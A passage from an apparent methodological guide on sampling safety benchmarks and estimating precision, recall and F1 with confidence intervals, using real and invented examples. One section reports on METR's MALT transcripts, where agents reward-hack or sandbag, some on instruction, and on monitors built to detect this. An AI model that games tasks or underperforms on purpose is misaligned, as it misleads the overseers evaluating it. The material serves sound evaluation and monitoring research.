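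His caution is justified. If the public questions were harder, models could have memorised a few of them and still scored lower. The two groups do differ in content. Immunisation and screening, where the models did best, accounts for 5 of the 30 public questions but 28 of the 112 held-out ones, which may explain part of the gap. In the other direction, 8 of the 20 questions on Aboriginal and Torres Strait Islander health are public, about twice the overall share, and models scored above average on those 20. Stratifying the draw by domain would have removed the first imbalance, and readers would have known whether the second was due to chance if the paper had stated its method.

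### Examples that are never scored

Some publishers release no part of the scored set. *M-GATE* (Burkert, Peljak-Łapińska and Zelený, 2026) tests whether models can spot grammatical errors in 30 languages, with 100 private sentences for each. Linguists wrote the public examples, about ten to twenty per language, for the benchmark, but these never entered the scored set.

Using leftover sentences as the public examples protects the scored sentences completely and leaves their prevalence unchanged, so the results need no adjustment. But the examples can differ systematically from the scored sentences. A sentence qualified for M-GATE only if at least two of five models misjudged it, and Burkert and colleagues then chose the hardest qualifying sentences for scoring. The leftover sentences are therefore probably easier than the scored ones, though still harder than everyday text.

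Selecting sentences by difficulty can greatly change a model's score. M-GATE's main measure is the Matthews correlation coefficient, which is 1 for perfect judgement and 0 for guessing. Gemini 3.1 Pro, one of the two best models, scored 0.36 on the benchmark and 0.94 on sentences that the linguists had checked but not selected for difficulty. A reader who tested a model on easier sentences could badly misjudge its private score.

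Choosing cases by their results also penalises the models that supplied those results. When Burkert and colleagues rescored the models using only sentences whose selection hadn't depended on a given company's model, Meta's models gained 0.11 relative to the others. Choosing public cases because a particular classifier got them wrong, or right, would similarly distort that classifier's score. The safest course is to draw the sample before running any classifier.

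Unscored examples can support inferences about rates if the publisher assigns cases at random to the public and scored sets. MLCommons did this with AILuminate's practice and official prompts. M-GATE's examples can't support such inferences because they are the ones that remained after selection.

### Keeping variants together

Safety benchmarks often contain the same request in several wordings, or many transcripts of agents attempting one task. If one variant is public and another is withheld, a developer can train on the first and score well on the second without improving on unfamiliar cases. The publisher should therefore group related cases, then draw whole groups.

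Splitting the groups can noticeably inflate F1 even when the public sample is small. Suppose the invented benchmark's 400 positive cases were 100 requests in four wordings each. If the publisher drew 50 of the 400 individually, about 116 of the 350 withheld positive cases would have a public variant. A classifier that trained on the public sample and learned to catch all 116 would raise its F1 on the withheld set from 0.713 to about 0.750 without getting better at requests it hadn't seen. Drawing 12 or 13 requests with all four wordings of each would release about as many positive cases and leave no withheld case with a public variant.

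The grouping unit depends on the material. *PHBench* (2026), which tests whether models can predict which start-ups will raise funding, groups launch posts by company. All of a company's posts go into a single split, because a relaunch of the same product could otherwise reveal the answer. The share of positive cases was still almost equal in the two splits with public labels, at 0.79% and 0.78%, so grouping needn't make prevalence uneven across splits when the groups are small and numerous.

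The *Generative Embedding Benchmark* (2026) kept all questions about one picture on the same side of the split. It used hashes of the decoded images to find exact copies and a looser, perceptual comparison to find near-duplicates in two of its sources. A later check found no pictures on both sides. A publisher of text prompts can similarly search for templates and source documents shared across the split, and have a person look at the closest pairs. In Akarajaradwong and colleagues' legal benchmark, no validation question shares its underlying legal question with a test item. METR's MALT release also kept transcripts of the same task together.

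Grouping makes the margins of error wider than they would be for the same number of unrelated cases, because four wordings of one request provide less information than four unrelated requests. If the groups are large, the publisher should report the number of groups as well as the number of cases.

### What to publish about the draw

A reader who wants to weight a sample needs the drawing method, the strata with their sizes in the full set, and the inclusion probabilities. The rules for grouping variants and excluding cases matter as well. For the invented benchmark, all of this fits into a short statement:

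> On 2 March 2026, before running any classifier, we drew 100 of the 2,000 cases. We first checked for rewordings of the same case and found none. All cases were eligible. We drew 50 of the 400 positive cases and 50 of the 1,600 negative cases at random without replacement. Each positive case therefore has an inclusion probability of 0.125 and a weight of 8, and each negative case has an inclusion probability of 0.03125 and a weight of 32. We used seed 42. An auditor can have the sorted case list and the script.

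The sampling date shows whether the publisher could have seen results before drawing the public sample. It also helps readers judge which models were trained before the public cases could have been in their training data.

The seed is the number that starts a computer's random-number generator. Anyone with the same seed, script and ordered list will draw the same cases, so an auditor can confirm that the publisher didn't swap any. But the auditor can't tell from the seed whether the publisher made only one draw. F1 varies considerably between simple random samples of 100, and a publisher who tried 20 seeds could expect to find a sample with an F1 of about 0.85. A conventional seed such as 42 makes this harder, but the publisher could still reorder the list. It is better to publish a fingerprint of the ordered list first and then take the seed from a number nobody controls, such as a later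 lottery result.

Publishing the seed is harmless when it only selects rows from a private list, because readers learn which row numbers the publisher drew but not what the withheld rows contain. Küpers can publish the seed for Ongiini-Eval-OW because both parts of that benchmark will be public, and developers only promise not to look at the blind part while building their systems.

The seed must stay secret if it can recreate the withheld cases. *MedPhysBench* (Nusrat, 2026) uses public programs that turn a seed into a medical-physics problem with its answer, so anyone with a test seed could generate the test item. Nusrat therefore publishes seeds 0 to 9 for practice and derives the test seeds from a secret key, along with publishing a fingerprint that fixes the test items' parameters without revealing them. The seed must also stay secret when a publisher draws the full set from a public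 collection, such as a database of chatbot conversations, because a developer with the seed and the script could repeat the draw and identify every withheld case. In both situations the publisher can still disclose the method, date, strata and inclusion probabilities, and can release the seed when the benchmark is retired.

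## Computing precision, recall and F1 on the full set

Outsiders have to estimate full-set results from the public sample, but the publisher of the invented benchmark holds all 2,000 cases and can simply count. The arithmetic is easy. Most mistakes come from decisions made before it, and those can move F1 by several points. A safe order of work is:

1. Freeze the cases, the labels, the classifier's settings and its threshold.
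2. Run the classifier on every case, public and withheld, with the same software.
3. Apply a rule, written before the run, to errors, refusals and missing verdicts.
4. Add up the four counts and check that they come to 2,000.
5. Compute precision, recall and F1 once, from those totals.

### Freezing the test and running it

Freezing means that nobody changes a case, a label or a setting after seeing a result. The threshold is the most tempting to change, because a publisher can try fifty values on the finished benchmark and report the best one. Oblakov, Sadiekh and Kokuykin (2026), in *HiveTraceGuard-Pro*, measured how much this could raise a score. Their small guardrail model for Russian and English flags a text when its score for "unsafe" is higher than its score for "safe". Picking the best threshold afterwards for each of their three development sets would have added at most 0.003 to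 their headline average, but on one slice of 945 chatbot responses it would have added 0.061. That slice has only 61 harmful responses, so a few verdicts make a large difference.

The settings include how each case is presented to the classifier. Oblakov and colleagues scored chatbot replies as if a user had written them, although they recommend marking them as the assistant's when the guardrail is deployed. On the one benchmark where they tried both, the recommended format scored slightly lower (0.799 versus 0.807). Long conversations also need to be checked for truncation, because cutting off the end may remove the message that the classifier is supposed to judge.

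The same software should score every case because two programs can get different verdicts from one model. Oblakov and colleagues ran their guardrail on the 945 responses with the program they used to compare it with other guardrails, and again with an internal one. Their published rates imply these counts:

| Program | TP | FN | FP | TN | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
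| Comparison | 51 | 10 | 23 | 861 | 0.689 | 0.836 | 0.756 |
| Internal | 50 | 11 | 38 | 846 | 0.568 | 0.820 | 0.671 |

The second run has fifteen more false positives and one more miss. Accuracy barely changes, from 0.965 to 0.948, but precision falls by 12 points. Only 6.5% of the responses are harmful, so the guardrail flagged just 74 in the first run, few enough that fifteen more false positives lower precision sharply. On a set of 6,355 disguised requests, 43% of them harmful, the internal program produced 25 more false positives and 15 fewer misses, and F1 was almost unchanged (0.853 and 0.852).

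If a publisher scores the public sample with one program and the withheld set with another, the results could differ because of the programs rather than the cases. Rescoring with a single program is a useful check. When Oblakov and colleagues rescored their development sets with the internal program, all 18 summary figures matched to ten decimal places.

Checking the total also shows that the two programs scored different numbers of responses, 852 and 813, from nominally the same public benchmark, Aegis 2.0. The 39 extra responses are all harmless. A reader could not tell this from the two precision figures alone.

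### Errors, refusals and missing verdicts

A classifier doesn't always give a verdict. The connection may fail, the output may be unreadable, or a language model used as a classifier may refuse to deal with a harmful prompt at all. Suppose that this happened with 100 cases of the invented benchmark, 40 positive and 60 negative, and that the publisher counted them as not flagged. The familiar F1 of 0.727 then depends on that choice:

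| Treatment of the 100 cases | TP | FN | FP | TN | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Not flagged | 320 | 80 | 160 | 1,440 | 0.667 | 0.800 | 0.727 |
| Flagged | 360 | 40 | 220 | 1,380 | 0.621 | 0.900 | 0.735 |
| Always an error | 320 | 80 | 220 | 1,380 | 0.593 | 0.800 | 0.681 |
| Dropped | 320 | 40 | 160 | 1,380 | 0.667 | 0.889 | 0.762 |

Dropping the cases with missing verdicts gives the highest F1 here, and the four counts then add up to 1,900 instead of 2,000. Compared with counting each missing verdict as an error, dropping these cases can raise a score but never lower it.

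Oblakov and colleagues drop missing verdicts and report how many there were. They ran 35 guardrails on 44 datasets, for 1,540 combinations. One combination has no score, and 81 others cover only part of the dataset. In the worst case, a guardrail gave no usable verdict on 421 of 1,709 rows, about a quarter. Their own guardrail missed only 3 of 77,643 rows, so dropping missing verdicts barely affected its score and mostly helped its competitors. They also keep a record of each missing verdict as an error so that they can calculate the stricter score.

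The best rule for the headline figure matches how people will use the classifier. A missing verdict should count as not flagged if the system lets text through when the guardrail fails, and as flagged if the system blocks it. If the publisher doesn't know which applies, counting every missing verdict as an error is the cautious choice. In each case the publisher should report the number of missing verdicts separately for positive and negative cases, so that readers can work out the other rows of the table.

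### Pooled F1 and averages of F1

Benchmarks usually have categories, and there is more than one way to get from category results to a single F1. Suppose that the invented benchmark has two:

| | TP | FN | FP | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Category A | 312 | 48 | 64 | 0.830 | 0.867 | 0.848 |
| Category B | 8 | 32 | 96 | 0.077 | 0.200 | 0.111 |
| Both, counts added | 320 | 80 | 160 | 0.667 | 0.800 | 0.727 |

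The classifier does well on A (F1 of 0.848) and very poorly on B (F1 of 0.111). Pooled F1, computed from the combined counts for A and B, is 0.727. Macro F1, the mean of the two F1 scores, is 0.479. Some people instead average the two precisions (0.453) and the two recalls (0.533) and put these averages into the F1 formula, which gives 0.490.

Pooled F1 measures how well the classifier does on the full set as a whole. Category A dominates the result because it has 360 of the 400 positive cases. Macro F1 measures how well the classifier does in an average category, counting each category equally however few cases it has. This is a reasonable thing to measure when category B is, say, biological weapons. The figure of 0.490 is harder to defend because it is the F1 of an imaginary category with average precision and average recall, and no group of cases in the benchmark has that F1. It would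 be better to publish the two averages themselves.

The publisher should choose one averaging method before the run, since choosing the most flattering one afterwards is a form of selective disclosure. If the publisher claims that the results cover the full set, pooled F1 is the natural headline figure, reported with the counts for each category.

Adding counts also matters when a publisher combines the public sample with the withheld set. With the 50/50 sample, F1 was 0.842 on the public cases and 0.713 on the withheld ones. Adding the counts gives 320 true positives (40 + 280), 160 false positives (5 + 155) and 80 false negatives (10 + 70), so the full-set F1 is 0.727. Averaging the two F1 scores instead gives 0.778, or 0.720 if they are weighted by the number of cases.

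The name "macro F1" causes trouble of its own, because people average over different things. Oblakov and colleagues use three F1 terms in one paper:

- *Harm-F1* is F1 for unsafe text, the same measure as F1 here.
- *Combined-F1* has the same formula, but comes from the comparison program and from safe and harmful cases pooled together.
- *Macro-F1* is the mean of harm-F1 and a second F1 that treats safe text as the thing to find.

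On the 945 responses, the internal program has a harm-F1 of 0.671 and a macro-F1 of 0.821. The macro-F1 is higher because most responses are safe and easy to recognise. On the invented benchmark, F1 for the negative cases is 2,880 / 3,120 = 0.923, so this kind of macro-F1 would be 0.825. It counts true negatives, so adding 10,000 easy harmless cases would raise it to 0.858 but leave ordinary F1 unchanged.

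*HaloGuard 1.0* (2026), a technical report on a guardrail from Astroware AI, uses "macro-F1" for the mean F1 over seven benchmarks. The smaller of its two models scores 90.9 out of 100. One of the seven benchmarks, SimpleSafetyTests, contains only harmful prompts. False positives are impossible on such a set, so precision is always 1 and a guardrail that flags everything gets a perfect F1. Without that benchmark, the smaller model's mean would be 89.4.

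F1 also makes recall look better on a set with no negative cases, where F1 equals 2 × recall / (1 + recall). Oblakov and colleagues' guardrail caught 142 of 156 attacks in a set they had reserved for a final test, which gives a recall of 0.910 but an F1 of 0.953. They point out that F1 does not measure false alarms here, and the same guardrail flagged 40 of the 71 harmless replies in that set. For a category with only positive cases, a publisher should report recall and leave F1 out.

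### Labels that nobody has checked

All these calculations assume that the labels are right. In MALT, its collection of agent transcripts, METR checked only some of them, and the published figures describe several different sets:

| Published figure | What it describes |
|---|---|
| 10,919 transcripts, 403 tasks, 21 models | The full set |
| 7,179 transcripts, 169 tasks, 18 models | The public sample |
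| 1,676 transcripts with a problem behaviour, 1,014 benign | The 2,690 transcripts that people reviewed |
| 8,229 transcripts, about 6% of labels wrong | The transcripts that METR presumes benign |
| Detection rates of 0.87 and 0.78 | Reviewed transcripts only |

METR withheld the transcripts of non-public tasks to avoid contamination and keep a private test set. The detection rates are for its best monitors for reward hacking (exploiting a task in a way its designers didn't intend) and sandbagging (doing badly on purpose), at a threshold where 5% of benign transcripts raise a false alarm. Each monitor's test left out transcripts with unrelated problems. For instance, the reward-hacking monitor was tested on distinguishing reward hacking from benign work, but not from sandbagging.

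METR was right to leave the unreviewed transcripts out of these results, because the roughly 490 wrong labels among them would distort precision. A hypothetical monitor that catches 80% of all problem transcripts and flags 5% of benign ones would raise about 2,173 flags on the full set. Around 1,736 of them would be correct, for a precision of 0.80. But about 395 of those correct flags would be on transcripts wrongly labeled benign, so only 1,341 would be counted as correct, and the measured precision would be 0.62.

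On the reviewed transcripts alone, the same monitor would have a precision of 0.96. This is correct for those transcripts, but 62% of them are positive, so it doesn't show what the precision would be on the full set or in real use. METR avoids the problem by reporting detection rates at a fixed false-positive rate, which don't depend on how common positive cases are.

The 62% also can't serve as a base rate, which is how often agents misbehave in practice. METR looked for reward hacking by checking suspicious scores and searching for words such as "cheating" and "exploit", which finds more cases than random sampling would. It found few natural examples of sandbagging and none of the most serious kinds, so it told Claude 3.7 Sonnet to sandbag. These prompted transcripts make up 1,505 of the 1,676 positives, and METR decided how many to make. Dividing the positives by all 10,919 transcripts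 gives 15%, which isn't a base rate either.

The prompted transcripts also affect recall. METR says they are often obvious, and that its monitors missed some blatant reward hacking that staff found by other means. A detection rate of 0.78 for sandbagging might therefore overstate how often monitors would catch an agent trying to hide it.

### Correcting labels after the run

Publishers sometimes revisit the labels after seeing the results. *HaloGuard 1.0* describes a large correction of this kind. Its developers took 1,420 cases in which their guardrail disagreed with the benchmark labels and judged each against their own written policy. They decided the benchmark was wrong in 731 cases and the guardrail in 648, and left 41 undecided.

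The developers attributed 77% of the apparent misses to wrong labels, but only 3% of the false alarms. For example, "Tell me a joke about men" was labeled harmful, but they judged it safe. After the correction, the smaller model's F1 rose from 0.909 to 0.953, and its miss rate fell from 9.5% to 3.1%.

Some of these labels look wrong, and the developers deserve credit for accepting nearly all the false alarms as real errors and for publishing the scores before and after. But they were checking their own product's failures, and every label they overturned improved its score. They also judged the cases by HaloGuard's policy, although the benchmarks' labellers had followed other policies. A prompt can be harmful under one policy and acceptable under another without either label being a mistake.

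The larger problem is that they reviewed only disagreements between the guardrail and the labels. They call the corrected figures a conservative lower bound because they reviewed only some of the failures and counted undecided cases as errors. That would hold only if the labels were right wherever the guardrail agreed with them. If annotators tend to label harmless prompts harmful, the guardrail has probably flagged some of those prompts too, and these count as true positives.

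In the invented benchmark, reviewing only the failures could raise F1 even though correcting all the labels would lower it. Suppose a reviewer finds that 40 of the 80 false negatives are harmless. They become true negatives, and F1 rises from 0.727 to 0.762. If 40 of the 320 true positives are also harmless, they become false positives. That leaves 280 true positives, 200 false positives and 40 false negatives, and F1 falls to 0.700.

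A fair correction of the labels starts with a random sample of cases, including those where the classifier and the label agree. The reviewers shouldn't know the classifier's verdicts and should use the benchmark's own definition of a positive case. The publisher then has to rescore every classifier with the new labels. HaloGuard's 0.953 can't be compared with its competitors' scores, because those still use the old labels.

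### When the publisher can label only some cases

Running a classifier on 2,000 cases may take minutes, but labelling them can take experts weeks. A publisher may therefore have the classifier's verdict on every case but only enough money to label a few hundred. It can still estimate precision, recall and F1, as long as it also labels some cases the classifier didn't flag.

That mistake is easy to make, because flagged cases are where the positive ones are. Labelling all 480 flagged cases of the invented benchmark would give the exact precision, 320 / 480. It would show nothing about recall, which also depends on the 80 positive cases among the 1,520 that the classifier didn't flag. The publisher has to look for those separately:

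| Group | Cases | Labelled at random | Positive cases found | Weight | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 480 | 240 | 160 | 2 | 320 TP, 160 FP |
| Not flagged | 1,520 | 380 | 20 | 4 | 80 FN, 1,440 TN |

These are the expected results. The inverse-probability weights described for the public sample recover all four counts from 620 labels. The weak point is that estimated recall depends on only 20 positive cases in the second row. If the publisher had labelled only 76 unflagged cases, it would expect to find 4 positives, each with a weight of 20. Finding 5 instead would lower the estimated recall from 0.800 to 0.762.

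The classifier's scores can help find the misses. Suppose that 60 of the 80 misses are among the 200 highest-scoring unflagged cases. The publisher could label all 200, plus 180 of the other 1,320. This takes the same 380 labels as before, but the typical error in the estimated number of misses falls from about 15 to about 11.

Gray, Lattimore and colleagues (2025), in *An AI-powered Tool for Central Bank Business Liaisons*, tested this approach at the Reserve Bank of Australia on a language model that picked out paragraphs about wages from notes of meetings with firms. At a threshold of 0.9, only 7% of paragraphs qualified, so a random sample of 600 would contain about 42 of them. The researchers instead divided the paragraphs into ten bands by score and took 60 from each. In 1,000 simulated repetitions, random and banded sampling were both right on average, but banding reduced the variance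 of the recall estimate from 0.034 to 0.014. It improved the precision estimate only slightly.

The F1 formula printed by Gray and colleagues contains a mistake. It computes F1 within each band and then averages the results, weighted by the size of the band. For the groups above, it would give 0.800 for the flagged group and zero for the unflagged group, which has no true positives. The weighted average is 0.192, but the real F1 is 0.727. Their reported simulated scores are close to the true values, so their program probably didn't follow this formula. The correct method is to weight the counts, add them up and compute F1 once.

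### Choosing cases by how much they matter

Importance sampling takes the idea further and gives each case its own chance of being drawn. Poms, Sarukkai and colleagues (2021), in *Low-Shot Validation*, build on a version that Sawade and colleagues worked out for F-measures, the family of scores to which F1 belongs. Let p be the probability that a case is positive, and F a first guess at the classifier's F1. The estimate varies least if the chance of drawing a case is proportional to

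- √(p(1 − F)² + (1 − p)F²/4) for a flagged case
- √p × F/2 for an unflagged case

With F at 0.727, an unflagged case with a 40% probability of being positive gets a value of 0.230, and one with a 1% probability gets 0.036, so the publisher would draw the first about six times as often. A flagged case with a 50% probability gets 0.321, because its label could add either a true positive or a false positive. The publisher would rarely draw unflagged cases that are almost certainly negative, which is reasonable because true negatives don't enter F1. Because the cases are drawn with unequal probabilities, the labelled ones then need inverse-probability weights.

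The publisher knows neither F nor p in advance. Sawade and colleagues used the classifier's own scores for p, which works badly if the classifier is overconfident. Poms and colleagues instead labeled the cases in batches. After each batch, they compared the scores with the new labels, corrected the probabilities, and used the corrected values to choose the next batch. In tests on image classifiers for rare categories, they could estimate F1 with a variance of 0.005 from as few as 100 labels. That is a typical error of about 0.07, which is still too large to tell two similar classifiers apart.

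To reduce labeling, they also restrict the early batches to the highest-scoring images. They acknowledge that this may miss some false negatives, but found that the gain in stability outweighed the loss. The trade-off is worse on a safety benchmark, because a sample limited to high scores could overstate recall by leaving out jailbreaks that the classifier confidently scores as harmless, which are the misses readers most need to know about.

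Yilmaz, Hayes and colleagues (2021), in *Sample Efficient Model Evaluation*, guard against an overconfident classifier by mixing its probability p with even odds, using 0.9p + 0.05. An unflagged case rated at 0.001 then counts as 0.051, which makes it about seven times as likely to enter the sample.

Yilmaz and colleagues also replace importance sampling with Poisson sampling, which uses a separate random draw to decide whether to include each case. Ordinary importance sampling can pick the same case twice and can't guarantee that any particular case is included. With Poisson sampling, the publisher can set the chance of inclusion to 1 for cases that would cause a large error if left out. The number of labels varies a little from draw to draw, so the labeling budget needs some slack. They found that this method gave smaller errors, both in theory and in experiments. The publisher can also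 use the same labels to estimate precision and recall, even if the cases were chosen with F1 in mind. If the publisher eventually labels all 2,000 cases, every weight becomes 1 and the estimate equals the exact count.

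## Putting error margins on the figures

The publisher of the invented benchmark ran the classifier on all 2,000 cases, so the F1 of 0.727 has no sampling error as a description of those cases. It may still be inaccurate if some labels are wrong, and it may change between runs if the classifier is a language model that picks its words partly at random. According to *evalci* (2026), a paper on a software library for comparing evaluations, the same model's scores on two runs can differ by more than the reported gap between two models. To account for this variation, a publisher can run the classifier several times and report the average F1 and its spread.

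Sampling error matters when readers use a score to draw conclusions about cases beyond those that produced it. They may apply the F1 to cases of this kind in general, although another 2,000 such cases would have given a slightly different figure. Or they may have only the public sample and want to know about the full set. The NIST guide *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026) makes a similar distinction. According to a summary by the trade outlet Executive Gov, it separates benchmark accuracy on a fixed set of questions from generalized accuracy across a broader population of similar ones.

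Statisticians express sampling error as a confidence interval. A method for 95% intervals should produce a range that contains the true value in 95% of repeated samples, and the share it actually achieves is its *coverage*. Using the interval to generalize beyond the benchmark assumes that the benchmark's cases resemble a random sample from a wider population. They rarely do in safety benchmarks, because people write or collect the cases on purpose. The real uncertainty is therefore at least as large as the interval shows, since the interval leaves out any difference between the benchmark and real use.

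### The finite-population correction

A reader who has seen 50 of the 400 positive cases already knows part of the answer for all 400. The finite-population correction takes account of this by multiplying the standard error (the typical size of the sampling error) by

√(1 − n/N)

where n is the number of cases in the sample and N the number in the set it came from. With 50 of 400 positive cases, the factor is 0.935, so the interval for recall becomes about 6% shorter. With 200 it would be 29% shorter, and with all 400 it would shrink to nothing, because the reader could simply count.

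The finite-population correction applies only to statements about the full set. A statement about cases in general needs the uncorrected interval, even when the publisher has scored every case in the set. *Mathematical properties and finite-population correction for the Wilson score interval* (O'Neill, 2021) adapts a standard interval for proportions to finite populations. It gives one version for the whole population and another for only the unsampled part. A reader who wants to judge the withheld set can use the second version.

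### Intervals for recall and precision

Recall and precision are both proportions. The textbook interval for a proportion p from n cases, the Wald interval, is p ± 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n). It works badly when p is near 0 or 1. If a classifier catches 20 positive cases out of 20, the Wald interval runs from 1 to 1, even though 20 cases can't prove that the classifier never misses.

The Wilson interval avoids this. With z = 1.96 for 95% confidence, its two ends are

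(p + z²/2n ± z × √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

For 20 out of 20 it runs from 0.84 to 1. The n in the formula is the denominator of the measure, not the size of the benchmark. For recall it is the 400 positive cases, and for precision it is the 480 flagged ones:

| Measure | Counts | Value | 95% Wilson interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recall | 320 of 400 | 0.800 | 0.758 to 0.836 |
| Precision | 320 of 480 | 0.667 | 0.623 to 0.707 |

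These intervals are for cases in general, so they don't include the finite-population correction.

Publishers can use the same reasoning to decide how many cases to collect. *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (Anglin, 2026) gives the sample sizes needed for a close relative of the Wilson interval. If true recall is 0.80, a margin of ±0.10 requires 61 positive cases, ±0.05 requires 245 and ±0.025 requires 983. If 20% of cases are positive, a publisher sampling at random would need about 1,225 cases to get 245 positives.

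### An interval for F1

F1 isn't a simple proportion, since true positives count twice in it. But it depends on one. Let J be the share of relevant cases (positive, flagged or both) that are true positives:

J = TP / (TP + FP + FN), and F1 = 2J / (1 + J)

F1 always rises when J rises, so a publisher can find the Wilson interval for J and convert both ends to F1. On the invented benchmark, J is 320 / 560 = 0.571, with an interval of 0.530 to 0.612. The interval for F1 is therefore 0.693 to 0.759.

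Lam and colleagues call this the Wilson indirect method and compare it with three others. They simulated a million test sets for each of 18 combinations of test size and classifier quality. With half the cases positive and precision and recall both at 0.8, they found:

| Method | Coverage, 25 cases | Average length, 25 cases | Coverage, 500 cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clopper–Pearson | 97.6% | 0.382 | 95.7% |
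| Wald | 90.5% | 0.343 | 94.8% |
| Wilson direct | 94.9% | 0.368 | 94.9% |
| Wilson indirect | 95.2% | 0.328 | 95.0% |

The Wald interval understated the uncertainty on small tests, and at 25 cases it extended below 0 or above 1 in 23% of the simulations. The Clopper–Pearson interval overstated the uncertainty. The choice of interval hardly matters on large tests. For the invented benchmark's overall F1, the Wald interval is 0.694 to 0.760, almost the same as the Wilson interval.

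The choice of interval method matters more for single categories. Category B of the invented benchmark has an F1 of 0.111, based on only 8 true positives among 136 relevant cases. The Wilson indirect method gives an interval of 0.06 to 0.20, and the Wald method gives 0.04 to 0.18.

The method assumes that the cases are independent and that the number of positive cases arose by chance, as in a random draw of 2,000. If the publisher had fixed the counts in advance at 400 positive and 1,600 negative cases, the margin for sets with the same mix would be about ±0.030 instead of ±0.033. The method applies only to pooled F1, so macro F1 needs a different method, such as the bootstrap.

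### What a sample of 100 can verify

The intervals are much wider for a reader who has only the public sample. Suppose a reader of the 50/50 sample gets exactly the expected results, with 40 of 50 positive cases caught and 5 of 50 negative cases flagged. The Wilson interval is then 0.67 to 0.89 for recall and 0.04 to 0.21 for the false-positive rate. The finite-population correction would shorten these intervals by only 6% and 2%, respectively.

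Uncertainty in the false-positive rate greatly affects precision because the full set has 1,600 negative cases. A rate of 0.043 means about 70 false positives, and a rate of 0.214 means about 342. Even with recall held at 0.8, full-set precision could range from 0.48 to 0.82.

This sample is consistent with the reported precision of 0.667, but it would be equally consistent with a false claim of 0.75. It could show that a claim of 0.90 was false, because that precision would require a false-positive rate of only about 2%. Releasing more negative cases would help most. If the classifier flagged 40 of 400 negative cases, the range for precision would narrow to 0.60–0.73 before any correction.

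Weighted counts can make the error margin on F1 too narrow. The weights scale the sample's results up to 320 true positives among 560 relevant cases, but the sample contains only 55 relevant cases. A normal approximation that uses the real sample sizes gives a range of roughly 0.60 to 0.85 for F1. Putting the weighted counts into the formula would give 0.69 to 0.76, as if the reader had seen all 560 relevant cases.

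### Recall when flagged and unflagged cases have separate samples

When a publisher labels only random samples of the flagged and unflagged cases, recall depends on two separate estimates, so the ordinary Wilson interval does not apply.

Webber (2012), in *Approximate Recall Confidence Intervals*, studied this problem for legal searches, in which lawyers must find the relevant documents among hundreds of thousands or millions. Webber tested nine methods in three settings, with 1,000 artificial collections per setting and 1,000 samples from each collection. Average coverage for three of the methods was:

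| Method | Varied collections | Large collections, few positives | Small collections, heavily sampled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recall as a simple proportion | 90% | 70% | 93% |
| Normal approximation | 94% | 86% | 93% |
| Beta-binomial simulation | 95% | 95% | 95% |

The third setting, with 1,000 to 10,000 documents, is the closest to the invented benchmark. The normal approximation did well on most collections and very badly on some, so the averages make it look better than it is. In a real legal-search competition, one team had an estimated recall of 0.778, and the normal approximation gave an interval of 0.485 to 1.070, although recall can't exceed 1. Webber's preferred method gave 0.451 to 0.928.

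That method, the beta-binomial simulation, works with each group separately. It starts from a weak assumption about the share of positive cases, equivalent to having seen half a positive case and half a negative one, and updates it with the labels. It then simulates how many of the unlabelled cases might be positive and calculates recall from the totals. After 40,000 repetitions, the middle 95% of the recall values form the interval. Webber suggests that the same simulations could produce intervals for precision and F1, but does not test their accuracy.

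If a small sample of unflagged cases contains no positive ones, estimated recall is 1 and the normal interval has no width. Webber points out that this gives people who evaluate their own systems a reason to label fewer cases. Small samples can also overstate recall on average. In one of Webber's examples, with 100 labels in each group, true recall was 0.25 but the average estimate was 0.31.

Webber found that using about 80% of the labels on unflagged cases gave nearly the shortest recall intervals in most situations examined. This leaves few labels for estimating precision, so a publisher who reports both measures, or F1, should divide the labels more evenly.

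### Bootstrap intervals

The bootstrap can estimate error margins for measures, such as F1, that have no convenient formula for them. A computer draws 2,000 cases at random from the benchmark's 2,000, allowing repeats, and calculates F1. It does this at least a thousand times, and the middle 95% of the results form the interval. This basic version, the percentile bootstrap, is popular but unreliable on small sets.

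In Anglin's simulations with a true recall or precision of 0.95, the nominal 95% bootstrap interval contained the true value only 66% of the time with 20 relevant observations and 38% of the time with 10. For recall, a classifier with a true value of 0.95 has a 60% chance of catching all 10 positive cases. When it does, every resample also has a recall of 1, so the interval runs from 1 to 1 and misses the true value.

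Anglin also tested intervals for F1, with 10% of cases positive and true precision and recall between 0.50 and 0.95. The percentile bootstrap's coverage rarely reached 90% for tests of 30 to 100 cases, and often stayed below 95% for tests of 100 to 300.

The proposed fix is to add one invented case to each of the four cells (TP, FP, FN and TN) before resampling. Without these pseudo-counts, bootstrapping a small sample with no errors would imply that the classifier is perfect. Adding them brought coverage for F1 to about 95% in almost all the simulations. Adding more can overcorrect, and for simple proportions, two pseudo-successes and two pseudo-failures sometimes reduced coverage to 25%.

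Adding the four extra cases to the full invented benchmark would change F1 only from 0.727 to 0.726. Adding them to a random sample of 100 with the expected counts would lower it to 0.708, so the publisher should use them to calculate the interval but report the original F1. Anglin recommends the bootstrap for F1, saying that no formula is readily available, but Lam and colleagues' method is simpler when cases are independent. The bootstrap is more useful when they are related.

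### Many cases from one request

Statisticians call a group of related cases, such as four wordings of one request, a cluster. A classifier that misses one wording will often miss the others, and the *design effect* measures how much this increases the variance of an estimate. For clusters of equal size it is approximately

1 + ρ(B − 1)

where B is the number of cases in a cluster and ρ, the intraclass correlation, measures how similar the results within a cluster are. It is 0 if the cases behave like unrelated ones and 1 if the classifier always gets a whole cluster right or wrong.

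Suppose again that the 400 positive cases are 100 requests in four wordings each, and that ρ is 0.5. The design effect is 2.5, so the 400 cases carry about as much information as 160 independent ones. Using 160 in the Wilson formula widens the interval for recall from 0.76–0.84 to 0.73–0.85. The interval for the public sample widens more. If the publisher keeps variants together, as it should, the 50 public positive cases count as only about 20, and the interval grows from 0.67–0.89 to about 0.58–0.92.

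Larger clusters widen the error margin even when the correlation within them is low. In Anglin's example of 400 texts with a true score of 0.90 and a ρ of 0.1, the margin is ±0.043 with 10 texts per cluster and ±0.093 with 50. A publisher with money for 400 cases should therefore write more requests and fewer variants of each.

Anglin simulated clustered data in which each cluster was a set of texts by the same person. Each simulation sampled between 5 and 50 people from a population of 2,000, with a true score of 0.90 and a ρ of about 0.1. With about 30 texts per person, an interval that ignored the clusters contained the true score only about 65% of the time. The same problem arises when several prompts come from one seed or several transcripts come from one task.

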